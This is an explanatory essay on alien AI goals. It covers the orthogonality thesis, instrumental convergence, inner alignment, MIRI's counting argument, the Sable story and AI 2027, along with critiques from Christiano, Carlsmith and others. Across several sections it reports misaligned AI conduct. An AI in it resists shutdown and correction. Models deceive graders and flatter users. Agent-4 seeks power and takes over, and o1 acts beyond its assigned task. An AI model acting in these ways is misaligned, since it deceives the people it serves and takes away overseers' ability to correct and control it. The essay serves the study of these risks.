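# Alien goals in AI doom scenarios, and whether training would produce them

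## What it means for an AI to have alien goals

An alien goal is a goal that an AI system pursues for its own sake, that its makers did not intend, and that people would not recognize as worth wanting. The standard example is an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Many accounts of how AI could destroy humanity depend on such a goal, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In these accounts, an AI far more capable than people uses up the land, energy and materials they live on because its goal gives it no reason to keep them alive, not because it hates them. Researchers disagree about whether current training methods would produce such a goal, and much of the disagreement is about how training works.

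### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random. The model produces an output, and an automatic procedure changes each weight slightly, according to whether that weight raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become useful. Engineers design the procedure and choose the data, but they do not set the weights by hand and can tell little about a model's behaviour by looking at them.

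In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in text such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A pretrained model can therefore simulate many characters, real and fictional, which the paper calls personas.

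Post-training turns this general predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge samples of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. For programming and similar tasks, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

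No one enters a goal into a model during training. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in *The Problem* (2025) that developers have no way to put a particular inner property into a model or to verify that it is there. They can only score what the model does. Developers do sometimes train a model on written descriptions of the traits they want it to have, and this has some effect. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. But these descriptions change the weights in the same way as any other training text, and developers have to find out afterwards what the model learned from them. Anthropic,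 the company that makes the Claude models, writes that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who the assistant character really is.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

Saying that a program has goals need not imply that it has feelings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, count a model as having goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. MIRI uses the example of the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plan as soon as the opponent blocks it. Ngo and colleagues take no firm position on how far existing language models have goals in this sense. They expect later models to have them to a much greater extent, because planning toward outcomes is an efficient way to do long, complicated tasks.

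A final goal is what a system wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with orange juice in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page of the online supplement to their book. Someone who likes orange juice wants it for the taste, but opens the car door on the way to the supermarket only because the juice is there. If the supermarket is empty, they have no reason to open the car door, though they still like juice. People sometimes come to value the means for its own sake, as when a driver who has made the trip a hundred times may grow fond of the road and miss it after moving away.

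Very different final goals can be served by the same means, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls instrumental convergence. A system that wants to count grains of sand and a system that wants to cure diseases will both do better if they keep running and nobody changes their goals. So we can predict, without knowing a powerful AI's final goal, that it would resist shutdown. An AI's resistance to shutdown also doesn't show that its final goal is alien, because an ordinary goal could lead to the same behaviour.

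### Why good behaviour does not reveal the goal

Suppose developers reward an assistant for answers that readers judge helpful, and it becomes very good at earning the reward. Its final goal might be to help people, or it might be to produce answers that people rate as helpful. As long as the raters judge correctly, both goals lead to the same answers and the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to expect one goal over the other. This is called underdetermination, meaning that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. If anything decides between them, it must be something other than the reward, perhaps what the model learned in pretraining or the kinds of pattern that networks learn most easily.

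The two goals lead to different rewards when raters make mistakes, such as when they approve a confident medical answer because none of them knows enough to see that it is wrong. If such mistakes occur regularly during training, a model that aims to convince people will collect more reward than one that aims to tell them the truth, as Ngo and colleagues point out. They cite an experiment in which further training on human feedback made language models better at persuading people that false answers were correct.

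Researchers have produced a simple case of the problem in a toy environment, which Ngo and colleagues also describe. They rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up another key always helped. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it could not use. The test was out of distribution, meaning that it presented situations unlike those the agent had met in training, and the goals of opening boxes and collecting keys led to different behaviour only there. The experiment shows that a system can stay competent while it pursues something other than what its makers rewarded. But collecting keys is far from an inhuman ambition, and the experiment doesn't show how strange the substitute goal is likely to be.

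### Three senses of "alien"

People who call an AI's goals alien may mean that nobody intended them, that humans would not recognize them as worth wanting, or that nobody can trace them to the training data or the training signal. A goal can have any one of these properties without the other two.

An assistant that cares more about its ratings than about its users has a goal its developers did not intend. But the goal is not inhuman, since plenty of people want approval, and it obviously came from the reward. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If a programmer built such a machine deliberately, its goal would be intended and its origin known, but hardly anyone would see the point of it. An assistant might also come to value honesty, as its developers hoped, without anyone being able to say which documents or rewards caused this.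 Its goal would be alien only because it could not be traced.

A goal can also be unintended and unrecognizable and still have a known source. Marks and colleagues began a Claude model's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model complete the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this. They think the model was drawing on the AI characters in its pretraining text, where paperclips are a common choice of sinister goal. The opening words implied that the model had a secret goal, so its answer is weak evidence that it had one. But the result does show that the most famous alien goal could reach a model through human writing.

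Explaining a goal after the fact is also much easier than predicting it. AI Frontiers' summary recounts the book's example of sucralose. Early humans who enjoyed sugar found energy-rich food and survived, and their descendants invented a sweetener that satisfies the taste but contains no energy. This is easy to explain afterwards, but an observer who knew only the rules of natural selection would have had little chance of foreseeing it. Tracing a model's odd behaviour to its training data therefore doesn't show that its developers could have predicted it.

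In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we should judge how alien an AI's motives are by how far its overall pattern of behaviour departs from that of a more human-like system. He argues that running on a messy mix of circuits and rules of thumb doesn't prove a model has alien motives, because human behaviour comes from a messy mix too.

### The orthogonality thesis

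Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any goal. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

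Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* defends the idea with a thought experiment. If a rich visitor from space offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. An AI that made paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem and could solve it the same way. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature.

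Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis holds even if, as some philosophers believe, there are moral truths and anyone who fully grasps them must be moved to act on them. That belief seems to rule out a brilliant paperclip maker, but he argues that a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths. Refusing to call such a system rational would not reduce its power to rearrange the world.

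This shows only that alien goals are possible, not that they are likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky stresses that possible designs include kind AIs as well as paperclip makers, and that the thesis does not predict which of them anyone will build. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes advocates for sliding from claiming that unfriendly AI is possible to claiming that it is probable.

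Showing that alien goals are likely, and not just possible, requires a further premise about how AI systems get their goals. Bostrom's premise, in the same paper, was that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He wrote this in 2012, well before developers began building assistants from models trained on vast amounts of human writing. He made an exception for digital minds copied directly from human brains, which might inherit human motives. Language models aren't copies of brains, but one of the main disputes now is whether learning from human text gives them something like human motives.

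### Three routes to an alien goal, and the main positions

In the simplest explanation of how an AI could get alien goals, training rewards good behaviour, many goals fit that behaviour (underdetermination), and the model ends up with one that nobody had in mind.

Another scenario begins with a goal that is nearly right. An AI might value human happiness but give no weight to variety, a flaw that would hardly show in an assistant with little power. The flaw becomes serious under extreme optimization, which means choosing, from a vast range of options, the one that scores highest on a given goal. The best future by this AI's standard might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. People would recognize most of the AI's goal but find the resulting world alien.

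A third route is reflection, in which a system examines and revises its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI clever enough to understand what its makers wanted would judge its goals by the preferences it already has, and so would not correct the flaws its makers see. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see that wanting this leads to more giant cheesecakes, and would find nothing to fix. They also think that reflection could remove good traits a system started with. A system that was curious but did not value its curiosity might replace it with calculation. On another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that progress in instilling humane goals could be undone in an afternoon.

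This is in tension with another of Bostrom's points, that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. He lists exceptions, such as an agent with preferences about what its goals should be. The reflection route is most plausible for systems whose goals are as tangled and unsettled as human ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs' goals to be tangled too, though in different ways.

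The main positions in the debate are these:

- MIRI holds that training does not fix what an AI wants, and that most of the goals it could end up with would be very bad for people.
- Critics of such counting arguments reply that a tally of possible goals, made in ignorance of how training selects among them, does not yield a probability.
- Some researchers look to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions among all those that fit the data, though Ngo and colleagues caution that a simple goal need not be a desirable one.
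- Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines a character learned from human text, which would make recognizable goals likelier, but they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.
- Those who regard human values as fragile believe that even a small error in an AI's values would leave a world worth almost nothing once a powerful enough system had optimized for them.
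- Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motives will be strange, and argues that they can still be safe if the AI reliably rejects chances to go rogue in the situations it actually meets.

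## How the stories portray the AI's strange goals

A story about a rogue AI has to give the AI some goal, even if the writer thinks nobody could predict what it would be. In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 story, the AI has preferences that nobody at its company wanted or foresaw. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes step by step how training could turn an honest assistant into a ruthless one. Many readers took the older story of the paperclip maker to be about a badly chosen instruction, so its moral has changed over the years.

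### Sable's unplanned preferences

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI owned by a fictional company named Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story begins in the near future, when Galvanic has just finished training Sable as a reasoning model. Such a model works through a problem at length before answering, and Galvanic gives it a large collection of mathematics problems.

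Training leaves Sable with a jumble of drives that nobody at Galvanic chose, rather than a single ambition like making paperclips. During its work, it notices for the first time that it wants to gain new skills. The story ends in human extinction because Sable's wants leave no room for people.

The book explains separately why an AI would pursue goals so persistently and why those goals would be odd. Training rewards persistence because a system that looks for another way when the obvious one fails will solve more problems. AI Frontiers recounts the book's example of o1, an OpenAI model that was told to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found a port that someone had left open and started the server itself, which nobody had trained or asked it to do. It then finished the task.

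The AI's goals are strange in these stories because training shapes preferences indirectly, much as evolution shaped the human taste for sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be about as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape. An AI that learned to win people's approval might, once it had enough power, drug them into expressing happiness. Or it might have a preference that it could best satisfy by doing something unrelated to people.

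Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that they made Sable think as it does to show "how AI is liable to have weird and unintended preferences". Sable's strange goals illustrate a view they already held, so the story is not separate evidence for it. They picked the setup because it was plausible and easy to write, and they call the ending their best guess about what is physically possible.

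They also made events more orderly than they expect real ones to be. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought it would make the fiction feel less plausible.

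The video channel AI in Context later retold the story in a 40-minute video. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the companion page, lists the video's sources and several critiques of the book. The video changes how Sable thinks. In the book, Sable has a long-term memory and does most of its reasoning in vectors, long lists of numbers that people cannot read. It thinks as one mind across 200,000 chips and produces more than a trillion vectors in sixteen hours. In the video, it runs as many separate copies and reasons in tokens, the fragments of words that today's language models write.

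AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two main reasons for the changes. The makers had to simplify the plot to fit the video, and they wanted Sable to resemble a larger version of current models, to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major design breakthrough. None of the changes they list concerns Sable's goals.

### How values look from outside

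Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a parable about aliens who care about having the correct number of stones in a nest. The aliens feel no need to justify this, though the number seems unimportant to a human reader. Love and fun seem obviously worth wanting to humans, who evolved to want them, but the parable suggests that a mind with a different history might find them as arbitrary as we find the stones.

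Yudkowsky had used a similar idea years earlier in *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species called the Pebblesorters. They all agree that nothing matters more than building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. Nobody knows how they came to care about this, though it may have begun with an accident of sexual selection a million years ago.

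*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* also addresses the hope that a more intelligent mind would have better values. The Pebblesorters' nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of only two or three pebbles and occasionally a "stupid" one of nine, while fish make none. This pattern looks like a law of nature: "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps."

A human reader can spot the mistake, since two and three are prime numbers and nine is not. We can work out which heaps the Pebblesorters would approve of, perhaps better than they can, but this gives us no wish to build any. Similarly, an AI could understand exactly what people value and not value it. Both parables make this possibility easy to imagine, and the orthogonality thesis states it more abstractly. Neither parable gives a reason to think that training on human writing would produce a mind as remote from ours as the Pebblesorters'.

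### Agent-4's ordinary ambitions

*AI 2027* explains in much more detail how the AI got its goals. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems to speed up its own research. OpenBrain writes a document, the Spec, that lists the goals and rules the systems should follow. *AI 2027* then predicts what would happen inside the models at each stage of training.

In AI 2027, pretraining and the first part of post-training produce a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The trouble begins when OpenBrain trains the model to act on its own in long, difficult tasks, because this training rewards success more reliably than honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders cannot tell honest answers from ones that only look honest.

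Training then loosens the assistant's concept of honesty, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The assistant also starts to treat honesty as something it may give up when a task requires it.

In the stories, some instrumental goals also become final goals. At first the model gathers information and resources and flatters people because it reasons that this will make it a better assistant. Repeating this reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The model then keeps pursuing these things for their own sake, having lost the original reason for them.

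Agent-4, the system that turns against OpenBrain, starts as a copy of its predecessor, Agent-3, and goes through much more training. Its main drives are to write code that works, find problems quickly and use computing power well. It has also picked up curiosity and a drive to gain power. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research. But the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and expand their influence, for much the same reasons that human organizations do. "AI 2027" compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profits and follows regulations only because he has to.

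OpenBrain did not intend these goals, but each comes from something that training rewarded. Most are also recognizably human, since plenty of people are curious, ambitious and devoted to their work. Agent-4 is alien mainly because it has almost no concern for what humanity wants. *AI 2027* compares this to how little most people care about the preferences of insects.

In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AIs kill all humans and later create human-like creatures that sit in office-like spaces all day, excitedly approving of what they see on their screens. A reader asked the authors why Agent-4 would lose the basic principle of not killing everyone when human ethics runs through so much of its training text. They replied that they were very uncertain. They thought it quite plausible that the AIs would care enough about living humans to keep almost all of them alive, perhaps in decent but very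 weird lives without power. They also suggested ways an AI could keep a moral principle but not apply it as intended, such as by deciding that deaths don't count as killing if they are a side effect of something else.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains that the writers had to pick one possibility for the story and were extremely unsure which was right. It sorts the candidates into six groups. Agent-4's goals belong to the group that combines proxies, which are things that correlated with reward during training, with goals such as power and knowledge that are useful for almost any purpose.

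A proxy could be much stranger than anything Agent-4 wants. An AI trained on thousands of video games might want score counters to go up, so a shiny counter in its office chat program would distract it from its work. Kokotajlo also considers an AI that takes its goals from science fiction about AIs.

He and two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely a given kind of goal was to feature prominently in a system like Agent-3. The figures add up to more than 100% because several kinds can be present at once.

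| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and broadly useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The three disagree widely, most of all about reward. Even the high estimates for proxies are for a broad kind of goal that includes far more than the story's particular mixture. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the authors had given the story's version a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He added that any specific guess was unlikely to be right because an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict.

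In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 thinks in vectors that humans cannot read, as Sable does in the book. *AI 2027* says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs able to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, because people could notice misaligned goals much more easily. The AI in Context retelling has Sable reason in tokens instead, and the story still ends badly. For both to be right, Sable's written reasoning would have to conceal what it wants, or people would have to miss the signs or fail to act on them.

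### From paperclips to squiggles

People often tell the paperclip story as one about obedience. A factory owner orders a powerful AI to make paperclips, and the AI carries out the order until nothing but paperclips is left. The lesson seems to be that we should choose our orders more carefully.

Yudkowsky says this was never his point. In the version he intended, the makers tried to give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settled on another that looks completely arbitrary to people. The online forum LessWrong's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* uses the new name to avoid this misunderstanding. The "squiggles" are tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Researchers call the factory owner's mistake a failure of outer alignment, because the AI was given the wrong goal. The squiggle version is a failure of inner alignment, because the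 AI did not acquire the goal its makers tried to give it, and more careful orders would not prevent that.

In Yudkowsky's sketch of how this could happen, a company trains a research AI, perhaps to obey human orders safely. Its engineers patch each sign of bad behaviour they see, but some tendencies arise in places they cannot inspect. As the system modifies itself, its tangled preferences settle into a stable utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. This function might have developed from something as trivial as a reward counter on a computer chip. Tiny molecular shapes might then score the most points per unit of matter.

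The squiggles are tiny because an AI that earns one point for each object of the right kind, and wants as many points as possible, will make each object as small as it can. But Yudkowsky allows that the AI might instead build giant mechanical clocks, or have goals more complicated than human ones. When asked for a number, he guessed that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, and said he could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

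### Whether a recognizable goal would change the plot

According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "hard calls" and "easy calls". They consider what an AI will want and how it will defeat us to be hard calls, but that we would lose control and die to be an easy one. They compare this to playing against the chess engine Stockfish, since nobody can predict its moves but everybody knows it will beat a human player.

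The comparison with Stockfish works better for an AI's strategy than for its goals. We can predict that Stockfish will win partly because we know it plays to win. To predict how Sable will treat people without knowing what it wants, we need a reason to think that most of the goals it could have would lead it to treat them the same way. Instrumental convergence provides part of that reason, but it does not determine what the AI would do with people once they could no longer stop it. *AI 2027* predicts that an AI like Agent-4 would try to take control, but considers it plausible that nearly everyone would survive.

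A story like Sable's can end just as badly when the AI has a goal that people would recognize as worth wanting. If Sable wanted only to prove theorems, mathematicians would understand the ambition, but Sable would still want more computers and would still resist any retraining that might end its interest in mathematics. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* has similar examples. An AI that wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers. One that wanted to eliminate cancer could do so by killing everyone who might get it.

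If Sable kept its strange preferences but also cared deeply about the people alive today and their control over their own lives, it would have to pursue those preferences without harming those people, and the plot would no longer work. The plot would also fail if Sable's strange goal were easy to satisfy. A Pebblesorter who wanted a single heap of thirteen pebbles would threaten no one. The plot needs an AI that wants a great deal and cares too little about people, and Agent-4 meets both conditions with drives that would be familiar in any ambitious company.

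Yudkowsky and Soares use the AI's strange goal mainly as a reason to expect that it won't care about people. If training produces preferences more or less haphazardly, a firm and well-aimed concern for people is unlikely to be among them. That is a claim about how training works, and it could be wrong even if every event in Sable's story is possible.

Strangeness also affects how bad the ending is. If Sable had replaced humanity with a galaxy of curious and affectionate minds, everyone would still be dead, but some readers might feel that something valuable had survived. Yudkowsky chose squiggles to rule this out. He insists that the things the AI makes, whether the size of a molecule or a solar system, would be worthless even to someone with a very broad idea of what is valuable.

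## The case that training leaves goals open and most possible goals are inhuman

MIRI's researchers have a general argument for thinking that training won't produce a firm concern for people, and it doesn't depend on any particular story. It has five steps:

1. Training rewards a system for what it does, whatever its reasons for doing it.
2. Many different drives would lead to the rewarded behaviour.
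3. Accidents of training largely decide which of those drives the system ends up with.
4. Human values are complicated, so it takes a great deal of information to specify even a goal that people could live with.
5. The system's drives will therefore almost certainly miss every such goal.

Unlike the orthogonality thesis, this argument is about the minds that training would produce, so evidence about training could show that one of its steps is false.

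### Many drives behind the same behaviour

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, keeps a change that improves the outputs even if it works for a reason nobody wanted. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns that certain actions bring the whip, but it doesn't come to care whether you live, and it may attack if you forget to feed it.

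Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes the same point in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book. He quotes an example from the book's online supplement, in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would acquire many such preferences. Any of them could lead the AI to paint the barn red, but they would lead it to do different things once it had more options. An AI that likes bright colours has no special interest in barns, and one that likes approving looks could find quicker ways to get them.

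Harms also lists things that today's chatbots might come to value for their own sake, including being polite, refusing to produce copyrighted material, solving mathematical problems and ending a reply with a question. He thinks all of these correlate with good behaviour in training but would make bad final goals.

### How accidents could decide which drives form

Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain why a cruder drive might arise instead of the intended one. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of their supplement, they imagine a squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and stores nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. Such a squirrel is possible, but it would need a brain that understood winter, eating and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had one. A slight urge to hide nuts was much easier for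 natural selection to produce, and it worked well enough. The human taste for sugar arose in a similar way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think gradient descent tends to reinforce whatever mechanism most easily improves the score immediately. Training has often rewarded language models for flattering users. If engineers could design a model's motives directly, they might give it the goal of improving people's lives, so that it offered praise only when praise helped. Instead, models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which can persist even when a user is losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives like this and inherit a variety of messy goals from it.

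Flattery is a good example of an unintended drive but not of an unpredictable one, since theorists say they had predicted for decades that a system trained on approval would seek it. The argument depends on many other drives that are harder to predict. The squirrel example makes such drives plausible but doesn't show how common they would be.

Harms describes the problem as overfitting, which happens when a model learns features of its training data unrelated to what its developers wanted to teach. Some of these features appear by chance because the data is limited, and others come from the people who supply the feedback. He writes that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

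Training might produce the same odd drives every time, and developers would still fail to foresee them if they didn't know what to look for. MIRI accepts that gradient descent is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple, barely adequate solutions first and then build on them.

### What it means for human value to be complex

In this argument, the complexity of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. The first million digits of pi look complicated, but a short program can print them. Proponents claim that no comparably short program could describe what people want.

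One reason to believe this is that people want so many unrelated things. MIRI mentions that we prefer frozen ice cream to melted and enjoy slapstick comedy, which would have been very hard to guess in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), point out that writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics have all argued that human values are complex.

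But a goal that people could live with might take far less information to specify than a full description of human preferences, because people could supply many of the details themselves. An AI might only have to leave them free to run their own lives, with enough land and energy to do so. Even then, it would need to know, for example, whether a person is free if someone has manipulated them, and whether a copy of a human mind running on a computer counts as a person. Nobody has measured how many bits it would take to answer all such questions.

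The number also depends on what the system already knows. "Be kind" is a very short instruction to someone who understands kindness, and a model that has learned the concept from human writing might need little more information to aim at it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the related point that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two languages.

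### An example in bits

Suppose people could live with an AI's goal only if 1,000 yes-or-no questions about it all had the right answers. Other questions, such as whether the AI enjoys slapstick, don't matter. Training gets 900 of the answers right, because a wrong answer to any of those would have led to bad behaviour, which the developers would have punished. The remaining 100 concern situations that never came up in training.

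If a goal depends on the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and training settles 900 of them, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the rest, or about 1.3 million trillion trillion. If only one of those ways gives a goal that people could live with, and all are equally likely, the chance of getting it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If training settled 990 of the answers, the chance would still be only 1 in 1,024.

These odds are tiny because the argument assumes that all the answers training leaves open are equally likely. The complexity of human value only determines how many questions there are. The table keeps the 100 open questions and varies how likely training is to get each one right, assuming the answers are independent.

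| Chance that training gets each open question right | Chance that it gets all 100 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | About 37% |
| 99.9% | About 90% |

MIRI's conclusion can therefore hold even if training is considerably biased toward human-like goals. If training has a 90% chance of getting each of the 100 open questions right, it will still almost certainly get at least one wrong. The conclusion depends much more on the questions being independent. Suppose instead that the model has learned a single concept that contains all 100 correct answers, and that training has a 50% chance of attaching the model's motives to that concept. The chance of an acceptable goal is then at least 50%, however many questions there are.

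MIRI makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. It compares the goals an AI might have to lottery tickets, most of which lose. MIRI writes that it would be a mistake to think our odds are 50% because we will either win or lose. That is correct, but we know the odds in a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of being drawn. If someone had rigged the draw, we would learn little from counting the losing tickets. The argument treats accidents of training as a fair draw, and critics deny that our ignorance about training justifies this.

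### A theorem about behaviour and goals

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that someone can see everything an agent does and still be unable to tell what its goals are. They were studying how an AI could work out what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to infer both what a person wants and how that person turns wants into actions.

In their model, a policy, written π, gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, to represent what the person wants. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so would learn nothing by watching for longer.

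The first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the behaviour, which proves the theorem. Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning. At least three explanations fit her behaviour equally well. She might like stairs and be good at getting what she likes, she might hate stairs and reliably choose whatever she hates most, or she might not care and climb them out of habit.

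An AI that tried to serve her without making any assumptions about her planner could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its shortfall, compared with the best it could have done, at least half as large as the worst possible.

It seems natural to reply that the self-defeating stair-climber is a needlessly complicated hypothesis. Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations, ought to exclude her. The paper's main result is that it does not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

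- Any planner and reward function that explain π can also generate it, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself.
- Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that program. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Each consists of π and a few extra lines of code.
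- Every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length. Reverse the sign of every reward, and add a planner that reverses the signs again before it plans. The behaviour stays the same, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such small changes take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and people judge their own values differently depending on the order of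 the questions.

People still manage to work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

The theorem also applies to trained networks. A record of what a network would do in every situation would fit any goal, given a suitable account of how the network plans. Researchers can therefore infer a network's goal from its behaviour only if they make further assumptions. Some of these are easy to accept, for example that a chess program that nearly always wins is not trying to lose.

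But the theorem gives little support to the claim that training leaves goals dangerously open. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening boxes showed this in its behaviour when its situation changed, so further observation could distinguish those two goals. The theorem's explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so a network that always behaved safely would be safe whichever explanation was correct. The difference would matter only if the network later changed how it plans but kept the same goal, for example by correcting what it took to be its own irrationality.

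The theorem also does not show which goals gradient descent is likely to produce. It assigns no probabilities to goals and does not imply that most are inhuman. Its measure of simplicity compares explanations of a policy that the observer already knows, whereas training determines what the policy will be. Researchers can also examine a network's weights and training data as well as its behaviour, although they still understand the weights poorly.

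### The reply from selective breeding

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of MIRI's worries, thinks that comparing training to evolution exaggerates the role of accidents. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" because people can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy, one that suggests a different and much more tentative conclusion.

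Christiano's own example is breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). He thinks the descendants would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully continued the breeding programme, it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

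Breeders also select for behaviour and cannot write a goal into an animal's genes. So Christiano can agree that training rewards only behaviour and that many drives would fit that behaviour. He disputes how much is left to chance, because breeders notice unwanted traits and select against them. In the bits example, breeders would keep settling more of the open questions and choose which ones to settle first. Christiano also denies that an AI's goals would have to survive a sudden jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase.

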